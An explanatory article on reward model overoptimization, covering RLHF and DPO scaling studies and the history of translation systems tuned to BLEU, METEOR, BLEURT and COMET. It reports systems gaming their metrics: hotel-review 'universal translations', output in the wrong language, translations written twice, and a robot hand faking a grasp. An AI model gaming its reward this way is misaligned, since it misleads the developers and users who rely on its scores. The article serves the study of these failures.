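The causal type can arise if informative answers tend to be long. A reward model trained on such answers may reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. An adversarial effect requires a policy that can work out how to manipulate the proxy. The researchers thought their policies were too weak for this, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that are capable enough.

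Suppose, for example, that the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d and α is 1. The gold score then initially rises two-thirds as fast as the proxy score, and the regressional effect accounts for the missing third. The researchers link β, and so the decline, mainly to the extremal effect, but they infer this from the shape of the curves and ran no experiment to isolate the effects from one another.

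A commenter on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper doubted that the effects would separate so neatly. Gao, writing as leogao, replied that some of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The reinforcement-learning formula gives the commenter's doubt some support. At d = 1, log d is zero, so α is the gold score at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Measuring KL in bits instead would change α by an amount that depends on β, so it's hard to see how the two parameters could measure different kinds of error. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because a change of units only rescales each parameter.

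### Training without a separate reward model

If overoptimization comes from exploiting a reward model's errors, developers might hope to avoid it by not training a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight from preferences. It starts from a mathematical fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ. The policy that best trades off reward against the penalty is

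$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving for the reward gives λ log(π\*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

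In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with other functions. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using seven values of λ. Their gold score was the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

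All three methods produced the familiar hump-shaped curve, in which quality rises and then falls. At large KL divergences, the policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Policy size hardly mattered in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

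The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which has essentially the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The evidence for a hump across training methods is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the preference data constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first and second responses, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest when those two are equally likely, whether the policy gives each a probability of 50% or gives each 0.5% and puts the other 99% on the third response, which no rater saw. They also trained a small network on an artificial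 task with a single preference and found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Their results also count against using an accuracy test to predict how much optimization a model can take. For policies trained with DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted preferences had little or no relation to how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries. IPO policies showed a weak relation, but it disappeared among policies of the same size.

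### How much optimization can the data support?

Neither team worked out how far a developer can optimize with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat this as a problem of selecting from random draws. Suppose the gold scores of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If you could draw N responses and always pick the one with the highest gold score, its expected score would be at most σ√(2 log N) above average. This limit is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000.

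One of two limits on the policy's gain is the KL budget K, which is how far the developer lets the policy move from where it started. A policy with a budget of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random responses, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the best-of-n curve, where the gold score grows in proportion to √KL.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average score in expectation. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the policy has about 2pM responses to choose from that it knows anything about. Together, the two limits give

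$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can reach at least about 70% of this upper limit when K and M are large. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and uses the M comparisons to compare every pair, which ranks them all. The policy then selects the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. A similar argument works when the comparisons are noisy.

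In practice, the budget K should grow with log M, because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and the data can't support a larger one. If p is 1%, for example, 3,000 comparisons support a budget of about 4.1 nats and a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the budget rises to about 8.7 nats, but the limit on the gain rises by less than half, to 4.2 standard deviations.

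This theory explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data. A policy that maximizes such an estimate can stop improving once it has used the information in the data, without getting worse on average. A neural network trained on the same data has no such guarantee. It can make large errors on unfamiliar responses and score bad ones too highly, and the formula doesn't account for those errors.

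To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They generated up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold score. They then fitted four two-parameter formulas to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, the formula using √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

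This is good evidence that each additional comparison has less effect than the one before, but much weaker evidence for the square root, since log M fits almost as well. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test found no clear difference between the two. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the test favored √(log M). When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

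The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts and 600 comparisons in the smallest dataset to 1,000 prompts and 300,000 comparisons in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from covering more topics, and collecting more comparisons for the same prompts might help less. The researchers selected and reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the results provide little direct evidence about PPO.

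### What a gold model leaves out

A model is convenient as the gold standard because it costs less than human labelers and is more consistent. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas the labelers on the summarization project agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this difference by using noisy labels, and the overall trend held. But random noise averages out as the data grow, so it is easier to handle than a consistent error.

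In the forum discussion, leogao distinguishes three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model may be inaccurate on outputs unlike its training data, it may fit the training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The synthetic experiments leave out the third gap because they define the gold model's labels as correct. leogao thinks this gap may account for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The paper mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on those people's judgments would have given the hand a high score.

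The gold model and the proxies may also share errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, all these models were versions of GPT-3. If they all score confident answers too highly, optimization will make the answers more confident and raise both scores, and the curve will show this as an improvement. The peak might come earlier if humans judged the answers.

An example from the paper shows how this can happen. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", the standard answer, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The gold model ranked these two answers correctly. But best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

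Stiennon and colleagues saw the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artifact of using a model as the gold standard. But they didn't fit a formula to it, and the three later studies used models as the gold standard. The evidence for the general shape is therefore much stronger than the evidence for where human ratings would peak.

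## What did translation researchers learn from optimizing BLEU?

Translation researchers began tuning systems directly to BLEU in 2003. They learned that a metric can agree well with human ratings and still be a poor target for optimization. BLEU itself worked fairly well as a target, probably because the early methods could adjust only a few parameters in each system. Several of the failures involved translation length, which even a weak optimizer can change.

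### Minimum error rate training

The leading systems of the time were statistical. They assembled a translation from a large table of phrase pairs and gave each candidate a weighted sum of features:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,h_k(x,y)$$

One feature might be the probability a language model assigns to the English, another how often the phrases were translated that way in the training data, and another the number of words. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score, so its translations depend on the weights. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing the weights that give the best metric score on a tuning set, a collection of sentences with reference translations. Researchers call the method MERT, and for years they mostly used it with BLEU.

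Changing a translation model's weights changes BLEU only when a different candidate ranks first, so BLEU has no useful gradient for an optimizer. Minimum error rate training (MERT) instead calculates where the top candidate changes. It can do this because each candidate's model score is a linear function of any single weight, and the ranking of two candidates switches where their lines cross.

In the earlier tablets example, let w be the weight on the language model. Suppose candidate A, *Take at most 3 tablets daily*, scores 2 + w, and candidate B, *Take no more than 8 tablets a day*, scores 1 + 2w. The system outputs A when w is below 1 and B when it is above 1, so MERT has to compute BLEU only once on each side of 1. BLEU is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. If this were the only sentence in the tuning set, MERT would choose a weight above 1 and the system would give the wrong dose.

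With a real tuning set, MERT finds the crossing points for every sentence and picks the interval with the highest overall BLEU. It repeats this search in other directions, then has the system translate the tuning set again with the new weights and adds the new candidates to the old ones.

By 2006, translation researchers were both optimizing for BLEU and using it to measure success. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, criticizes conference papers for routinely claiming better translations on the basis of higher BLEU scores, without showing any example translations.

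### A better metric can be a worse target

Och expected that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Cer, Manning and Jurafsky tested this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (2010). They used MERT to tune the same systems to different metrics and asked people which translations they preferred.

TER and METEOR were two alternatives to BLEU. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference, and a version called TERp also accepts synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. Earlier studies had found that these metrics agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did.

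The researchers tuned a Chinese–English system with 14 weights and an Arabic–English system with 16. For each pair of tuned systems, crowd workers were shown a human reference and compared the two systems' translations of 200 sentences. Three workers judged each sentence. The table shows how often they preferred the BLEU-tuned system.

| Rival system tuned to | Chinese–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|
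| TERp | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| METEOR, default settings | 47.5% | 54.5% |
| METEOR, ranking settings | 54.5% | 62.0% |

Only the 57.5% and 62.0% results are statistically significant, and the first could easily be luck, since its p-value is 0.02 and the paper lists 25 comparisons. TERp tuning was also erratic. When the researchers repeated it from five sets of random starting points, the systems' BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for BLEU tuning.

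The evidence for the 62.0% result is much stronger (p < 0.001). The result is also more surprising, because METEOR's developers had chosen the ranking settings to match human rankings of translations from WMT's 2007 competition.

METEOR's treatment of length is a likely cause. Let P be the share of the translation's words that match the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that the translation matches. METEOR combines them as

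$$F=\frac{PR}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}$$

and then lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. The ranking settings use α = 0.95. A translation that contains every word of the reference but is twice as long has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so F is 0.95. One that is half as long as the reference, with every word correct, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so F is only 0.51. Padding costs almost nothing. This presumably did little harm when METEOR was ranking systems that nobody had tuned to it, since few of them would have padded their translations.

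With α = 0.5, both translations get 0.67. When Cer and colleagues made this change to the ranking version of METEOR and tuned the Arabic–English system to it, the crowd workers no longer clearly preferred the BLEU-tuned system (50.5%). This suggests that length was a large part of the problem, although a direct comparison of the two METEOR versions was inconclusive, with 54% preferring the α = 0.5 version.

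TER's results suggest another reason why a metric that agrees better with people may not be better for tuning. An older metric, word error rate, counts only insertions, deletions and substitutions. TER also counts moving a phrase as a single edit, which improved its agreement with human judgments. But the crowd workers could hardly distinguish systems tuned to TERp from systems tuned to word error rate. The researchers suspected that phrase-based systems had no features for telling good reorderings from bad ones. If so, the change improved how the metric measured something the systems couldn't control.

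The experiment covers only two language pairs, and crowd workers can be unreliable judges of translation, as Freitag and colleagues later found. The result still refutes Och's assumption as a general rule. Cer and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a new metric also test the translations of systems tuned to it.

### Testing metrics as targets

The following year, WMT's organizers ran a pilot "tunable metrics" task to test whether tuning one fixed system to different metrics would make a difference (*Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, 2011). Ordinary metric competitions score existing translations and compare the scores with human judgments, so they can't detect a metric that fails only when optimized. Participation was by invitation, and WMT11's *Invitation-only Task* (2011) warned participants that they would be guinea pigs.

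METEOR's developers responded to the distinction by splitting their metric. *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) presents Ranking and Adequacy versions for agreeing with human judgments, and a more balanced Tuning version for optimization. They report that the Tuning version outperformed BLEU when used with MERT. Lavie had earlier suggested the α = 0.5 setting to Cer and colleagues.

METEOR needed a separate version for tuning because agreement with raters was not all that mattered. RLHF developers face the same choice when they select a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences, a test on which METEOR's ranking version would have scored well.

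### Why optimizing BLEU+1 produced short translations

MERT works well with a dozen or so weights, but by around 2010 some systems had thousands, so researchers turned to newer optimizers such as MIRA and pairwise ranking optimization (PRO). PRO takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and trains the system to rank them in the same order as the metric does. Like DPO, it uses the pairs to directly train the system that produces the output, but scores from an automatic metric determine which translation in each pair counts as better.

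PRO needs a score for each sentence, but BLEU gives zero to any sentence without a matching four-word sequence. PRO's developers therefore used BLEU+1, a variant that adds one to both the number of matches and the number of possible matches at each sequence length. Users of PRO then noticed that their translations were too short.

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced most of the problem to the metric. BLEU+1 adds a match, which amounts to assuming that the reference has one more word, but its penalty for short translations still uses the original reference length. The translation therefore gets the extra match without having to be any longer.

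The researchers corrected this by adding one to the reference length too. If the reference has 8 words, the original penalty multiplies the score of a 7-word translation by 0.87. The corrected penalty multiplies it by 0.75 and disappears only when the translation reaches 9 words.

Scoring sentences separately also caused problems. Ordinary BLEU adds up lengths over the whole test set, so a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another, which BLEU+1 doesn't allow because it scores each sentence alone. To separate the effect of the metric from that of the optimizer, the researchers swapped the metrics between PRO and MIRA. The table shows the ratio of translation length to reference length for two Arabic–English tuning sets.

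| Optimizer and target | News and web text, 4 references | TED talks, 1 reference |
|---|---|---|
| PRO, BLEU+1 on each sentence | 0.981 | 0.958 |
| PRO, BLEU over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 on each sentence | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| MIRA, BLEU over many sentences | 1.006 | 1.002 |
| MERT, BLEU over the whole set | 0.997 | 1.005 |

PRO and MIRA both produced short translations when the target was BLEU+1, but neither did when it was BLEU computed over many sentences. PRO's translations were shorter than MIRA's even with the same target, so the optimizer also seems to add a small bias toward shorter output.

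This is a mild case of a proxy score rising at the expense of the measure it stands for. On the first tuning set, PRO with BLEU+1 got a higher average sentence-level BLEU score than PRO with BLEU over many sentences (46.20 against 45.83), but a lower BLEU score for the whole set (45.65 against 45.83). Although the two measures are almost the same, a small flaw in one of them shortened the translations by 2% to 5%.

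Correcting the penalty raised BLEU on all three test sets, by 0.04 to 0.65 points. Another fix, which gave translations a bonus for being longer than the reference, helped on the first dataset but made the TED translations too long and lowered BLEU by up to 0.71 points. The optimizers had exploited a flaw in BLEU+1, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge the translations, so it's unclear how much a reader would have minded.

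### When the optimizer breaks

Adding one match matters less in a long sentence, so the same researchers tried tuning PRO on the longer half of their tuning sentences. *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) reports that PRO then scored only 44.6 BLEU on the test set, about three points below MERT and MIRA.

In the first round of tuning, the better translation in each pair was slightly longer than the worse one, with averages of 45.2 and 44.6 words. PRO learned to produce longer translations and overshot. By the third round, the worse translations averaged 261 words, compared with about 53 for the references, and scored an average of 2.2 out of 100 on BLEU+1. The researchers called these translations monsters. One consisted largely of "the", "of" and "that" repeated, and another strung together unrelated phrases about Pearl Harbor and tourism income.

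PRO couldn't recover because of how it chose its training pairs. It sampled 5,000 pairs of candidates for each sentence and kept the 50 with the largest difference in BLEU+1. Once monsters appeared, nearly all of these pairs consisted of a monster and a reasonable translation, so the system learned nothing about choosing between two reasonable ones. PRO also kept the candidates from every round in its pool, including the monsters.

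This was not overoptimization, because BLEU+1 correctly gave the monsters very low scores. The swap experiment also showed that the metric was not at fault. MIRA did well with BLEU+1 as its target (47.6 BLEU), while PRO did even worse with MIRA's version of BLEU (21.4).

The fixes changed how pairs were chosen and kept the metric the same. Choosing pairs at random raised the test score to 47.9, and discarding pairs with a large difference in length raised it to 48.1. On the full tuning set, where monsters had not become a problem, choosing at random slightly lowered the score, probably because many of the pairs were too similar to learn much from.

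This is a reason for anyone training on preferences to be careful about using only the clearest ones, and to check the proxy score before blaming the reward model for degenerate output. If the proxy score has also fallen, the optimizer is a more likely cause.

### Did weak optimizers hide BLEU's faults?

BLEU has flaws that these experiments barely exposed. Cer and colleagues point out that you can rearrange the matching parts of a translation around a wrong word without lowering its score. If BLEU ignores capital letters, *Tablets a day 8 take no more than* and *Take no more than 8 tablets a day* both score 0.5.

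*12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, an article on the metric's history, describes 2016 work by Smith and colleagues showing that translations with very high BLEU scores can be unintelligible. An optimizer that could search freely for high BLEU scores might therefore produce unintelligible translations.

MERT could only change how much weight the system gave to its existing features, and every change affected every sentence. Lowering the weight on the language model might produce some scrambled translations with high scores, but it would probably ruin many more sentences and lower BLEU overall. Length was easier to exploit because systems typically had a feature for the number of words, so changing one weight could make all the translations longer or shorter. This may be why the flaws in METEOR and BLEU+1 showed up even with weak optimizers.

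Even with a weak optimizer, a higher BLEU score did not always mean a better translation. The same article reports that in 2015 Tan and colleagues (a different group from ReMedy's developers) built a system that scored much higher than a baseline on BLEU, but people rated its translations as worse. This doesn't necessarily mean that the system exploited BLEU, since a metric can also score an ordinary change incorrectly.

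Neural networks gave optimizers far more freedom. Ordinary training teaches a neural translation system to predict each word of a reference translation given the correct preceding words. In use, the system continues from its own words, and researchers score the whole translation with a metric. From 2016, several groups tried to close this gap between training and use with reinforcement learning, using BLEU or a similar score as the reward.

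According to Gehrmann, rewards based on word overlap led to text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Researchers tried to prevent this by designing extra rewards or keeping the ordinary training loss alongside the reward. He says metrics based on meaning later reduced the problem considerably.

This fits the idea that BLEU's faults had gone unnoticed because optimizers were weak, but it doesn't prove it. Gehrmann's account covers summarization and image captioning as well as translation, and the systems had changed along with the optimizers. A controlled test would apply weak and strong optimization to the same system and have people judge the results, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries.

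Researchers also disagreed about whether the gains from reinforcement learning came from the reward at all. Choshen and colleagues questioned this in 2020, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer challenged their criticisms in 2021. A rise in BLEU after training with BLEU as the reward doesn't prove that the system learned from the reward, because the training procedure can change the system's output in other ways. Researchers can check by training the same system with a reward that carries no information, such as the same value for every translation, and seeing whether BLEU rises just as much.

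## What happens when a translation system is trained against a learned metric?

Training against a learned metric often improves a translation system at first and then damages it, as in RLHF. The damage can be far worse than the gradual decline in Gao and colleagues' curves. One system produced the same hotel review for over a third of its test sentences, and another translated almost everything into the wrong language. Other systems kept improving for as long as the researchers trained them.

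### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training (MRT) is one way to train a neural translation system against a metric. The system first learns from reference translations in the ordinary way. It then generates several candidate translations of each source sentence x, the metric gives each candidate y a score S(y), and training adjusts the system to raise the expected score:

$$\sum_{y\in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(y\mid x)\,S(y)$$

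Here 𝒴(x) is the set of candidates and P is the system's probability for each one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from writing the same goal as minimizing an expected loss, or risk. MRT can change every parameter in the network, rather than only the dozen or so weights that MERT could change.

Suppose a system gives the four tablet translations from the first section probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Their metric scores were 78, 82, 50 and 30, so the expected score is 68.8. Training makes the two translations that score above this average more likely and the other two less likely. The strongest push goes to *Take no more than 8 tablets a day*, which has the highest score even though its number is wrong.

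### One hotel review for a third of the test set

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MRT to look for flaws in six metrics. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are trained on human ratings, BERTScore and BARTScore use pretrained language models without ratings, and BLEU counts matching words. The researchers trained systems to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English, and generated 12 candidates per sentence. For each metric, they kept the version of the system that scored highest on it and measured how the other metrics had changed.

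The table shows the English–German results. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.

| Metric optimized | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | −32% | 0% | +3% |

Optimizing BLEU itself changed nothing, probably because the researchers had already used BLEU to choose the starting system.

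The most common output of the system trained on BLEURT was a hotel review, which it produced for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. It produced a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386. The review praised the hotel's location and staff, then praised both again, using the garbled word *hilfehilfsbereit* ("helphelpful") each time.

BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and doesn't use the source. It scored the hotel review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference.

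The researchers found universal translations for BLEURT and BARTScore, but none for COMET or UniTE. BARTScore's were cruder than BLEURT's. When the researchers trained a German–English system against BARTScore, the most common outputs were the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

The hotel review could take over only if BLEURT overrated it and the system already produced similar text. The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, which made the system likely to generate such text. The researchers suspect that training data also explains why BLEURT overrates hotel reviews, since its developers trained it partly on artificial examples derived from translation data. They attribute BARTScore's flaw to its design, because it scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and simple, repetitive text is easy to predict.

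Whether optimizing a metric led to collapse also depended on the language. Optimizing BLEURT cut BLEU by 97% for English–Chinese and 51% for English–Finnish, but by only 1% to 7% for the three directions into English, where COMET and UniTE scores rose.

COMET's good result is weaker evidence than it looks. COMET scores stopped rising after 300 to 800 training steps, while BLEURT scores kept rising for 5,750 steps on English–German. This could mean that COMET has no universal translations, or that MRT never found one. The candidates came from beam search, which covers only translations that the system already gives a high probability. Optimizing COMET also lowered BLEU in all six directions, by 3% to 15%, and no human raters checked whether the translations had got worse.

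### Training on the best of eight

A year later, researchers showed that QE versions of COMET could ruin a translation system too. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used a method called RAFT, which turns best-of-n into a training loop:

1. Take 1,024 source sentences and sample eight translations of each.
2. Score the translations with a QE metric and keep the best one for each sentence.
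3. Fine-tune the system on the translations kept.
4. Repeat with new sentences and the updated system.

The researchers ran the loop 10 times with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 times with NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model. They had first fine-tuned both on ordinary translation data.

The metric could mislead the system by scoring wrong outputs above correct ones. In one example, the source was a Chinese heading, and the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, starting with "Always drink responsibly", scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the system was supposed to translate into English.

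Such errors were rare early in training, then suddenly became common. The loop explains how this can happen. Suppose an error appears in a fraction p of the system's translations and always gets the highest score. A set of eight candidates contains at least one such error with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. If the system learns to copy the selected translations exactly, this becomes the error rate in the next round, and after t rounds it is

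$$1-(1-p)^{8^t}$$

An error that starts in 0.1% of translations then appears in 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. The growth is slower in practice because a real system copies the selected translations less exactly, and a real metric doesn't always score translations with the error highest. But a developer who checks the first few rounds could still see almost nothing wrong.

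### Fluent translations in the wrong language

The worst results came from NLLB on a group of four low-resource translation directions, where little training data exists. The table compares the system before and after training with the QE metric COMET-QE-DA. BLEURT and the reference-based version of COMET measure quality, and chrF measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the reference.

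| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

He and colleagues read the translations and found that many were in the wrong language. A developer who looked only at average COMET would have concluded that training had helped. With UniTE as the QE metric, COMET rose to 73.5 and BLEURT fell to 39.4, a slightly worse result.

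A QE metric is especially easy to exploit in this way because its input contains only the source and the translation, not the language the user asked for. A good Ukrainian translation can therefore score well even when the user wanted Czech. A chatbot's reward model, by contrast, takes the whole prompt as input.

Reference-based COMET has a reference translation in the right language to compare against, but it still penalizes output in the wrong language too lightly. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted Ukrainian output as Russian, it scored nearly as well as real Russian output. Even Chinese output submitted as Russian scored 0.536, higher than the 0.463 for fluent but unrelated Russian sentences.

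Newer metrics haven't solved the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, on many translation directions at once. As the reward, they used the QE mode of MetricX-24, which they describe as the state of the art in WMT's 2024 metrics competition. They optimized the model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each output's reward with the average for other outputs to the same prompt.

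The share of the model's translations that were in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training to 92.4% afterwards. For translations out of the seven languages the researchers tested most fully, spBLEU (a version of BLEU designed to work across many languages) fell from 15.7 to 1.5. The reward included a small KL penalty, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

The researchers found an odder exploit when they trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the QE score alone: it learned to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 works with or without a reference, and its developers trained it on inputs that join the available texts. Liu and colleagues think the second copy therefore served as a reference that the first copy matched. The small model did this in every case, but the larger models never did.

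### Do these systems follow the RLHF curve?

Translation quality can fall even as the reward rises. He et al. used COMET-QE-DA as the reward for four combinations of model and language group, and plotted the reward and translation quality, measured by BLEURT, during training. BLEURT rose and then fell in two of them, fell from the start in one, and never fell in the other. When they switched to other QE metrics, most runs still showed a rising reward and falling quality.

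Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, saw a rise and fall in a system for translating Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model was more like a chatbot's reward model than like COMET. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 60,000 pairs of translations. In each pair, the preferred translation came from GPT-4o and the other from Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. They then trained Qwen against this reward model using GRPO with no KL penalty.

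The reward rose throughout training. GPT-4o also scored Qwen's translations and its own, and the gap between the two sets of scores first narrowed and then widened. Qwen had begun to translate sentences that weren't in the source.

The reward model had chosen the preferred translation 99.5% of the time. This should have been a warning, because human raters agree far less often. The reward model had probably learned to recognize the style of the two models, which was enough to pass the accuracy test but of little use once training had changed how Qwen writes. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the high accuracy to the uniformity of the data and the later failure to the change in Qwen's outputs. This is the extremal Goodhart effect, which Gao and colleagues thought caused the declines they saw.

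The table sorts the runs for which the researchers describe how quality changed during training.

| Run | Reward | Gold score | What happened to the gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, two settings | COMET-QE-DA | BLEURT | Rose, then fell |
| He and colleagues, one setting | COMET-QE-DA | BLEURT | Fell from the start |
| He and colleagues, one setting | COMET-QE-DA | BLEURT | Rose without falling |
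| Li and colleagues | Reward model trained on translation pairs | GPT-4o | Rose, then fell |
| Yan and colleagues, English–German | BLEURT | COMET and UniTE | Rose, then collapsed |

An immediate fall is consistent with the RLHF curve. In both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, the peak comes early when β is large relative to α, so a plot with only a few points could miss it. A run without a fall may have stopped before the peak. Testing either explanation, or the formulas themselves, would require the KL divergence at each point. These plots show training steps or rounds instead, so they support only the general shape of the curve.

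The effect of training depends heavily on the starting model. On the low-resource languages, LLaMA-2 and NLLB started with almost the same BLEURT score and were trained against the same QE metric, but LLaMA-2's score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 while NLLB's fell from 59.4 to 41.4. These test results suggest that LLaMA-2 on low-resource languages was the setting where BLEURT never fell.

He and colleagues suggest that the language pairs, the reward model and the starting model may all affect how bad overoptimization gets. Training settings may also have contributed, since NLLB was trained for twice as many rounds at ten times the learning rate. The models differ in design, so these settings aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to call a metric safe just because one system was trained on it without serious overoptimization.

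### How good were the gold scores?

None of these runs used human ratings as the gold score. Yan and colleagues used other metrics and read samples of the output, which exposed obvious failures, such as a hotel review given as the translation of a news text, but would not have detected a small decline in quality.

He and colleagues chose BLEURT as their main measure because COMET had risen while the translations got worse. COMET and the QE metrics they optimized are similar models, and developers train most such metrics on the same WMT ratings. BLEURT's training data includes some of these ratings, so it could have missed errors too. But chrF fell along with BLEURT, which supports the finding that quality declined, because chrF isn't a trained model and can't have learned the same mistakes.

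Li and colleagues asked three people to rate some of the subtitle translations and found that their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o had also written the translations that the reward model learned to prefer, and the judging prompt included a reference translation. If GPT-4o favored its own style when judging, it would probably share the reward model's bias. The fall in GPT-4o's scores is therefore fairly convincing, but the earlier rise may partly reflect Qwen learning to write like GPT-4o.

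### Blocking the exploits

He and colleagues repaired the reward with two rules. They rejected any translation that language-identification software judged to be in the wrong language, and any whose length relative to its source fell outside the range that covered the most common half of their training data. A rejected translation received a reward of minus infinity, so the system never trained on it unless all eight candidates broke the rules.

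With these rules, BLEURT rose steadily in all four plots. In the worst case from earlier, it rose from 59.4 before training to 65.9, whereas without the rules it had fallen to 41.4. The reward usually rose more slowly than it had without the rules, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT improved. Some of the reward gained without the rules had evidently come from the errors.

When the researchers used UniTE to train NLLB on high-resource languages, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 60.5 even with the repair. They suspect the cause is errors that the rules can't detect, such as invented content of a normal length. They also tried the repair with MRT, which had overoptimized without it, but couldn't get training to stabilize.

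Professional translators then compared translations by LLaMA-2 before and after training with the repaired reward. They judged the trained system's translation to be at least as good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. These figures include ties, so they are better evidence that training rarely did harm than that it often helped. The translators didn't see translations from the system trained with the unrepaired reward, so the study can't show how far that system's quality fell.

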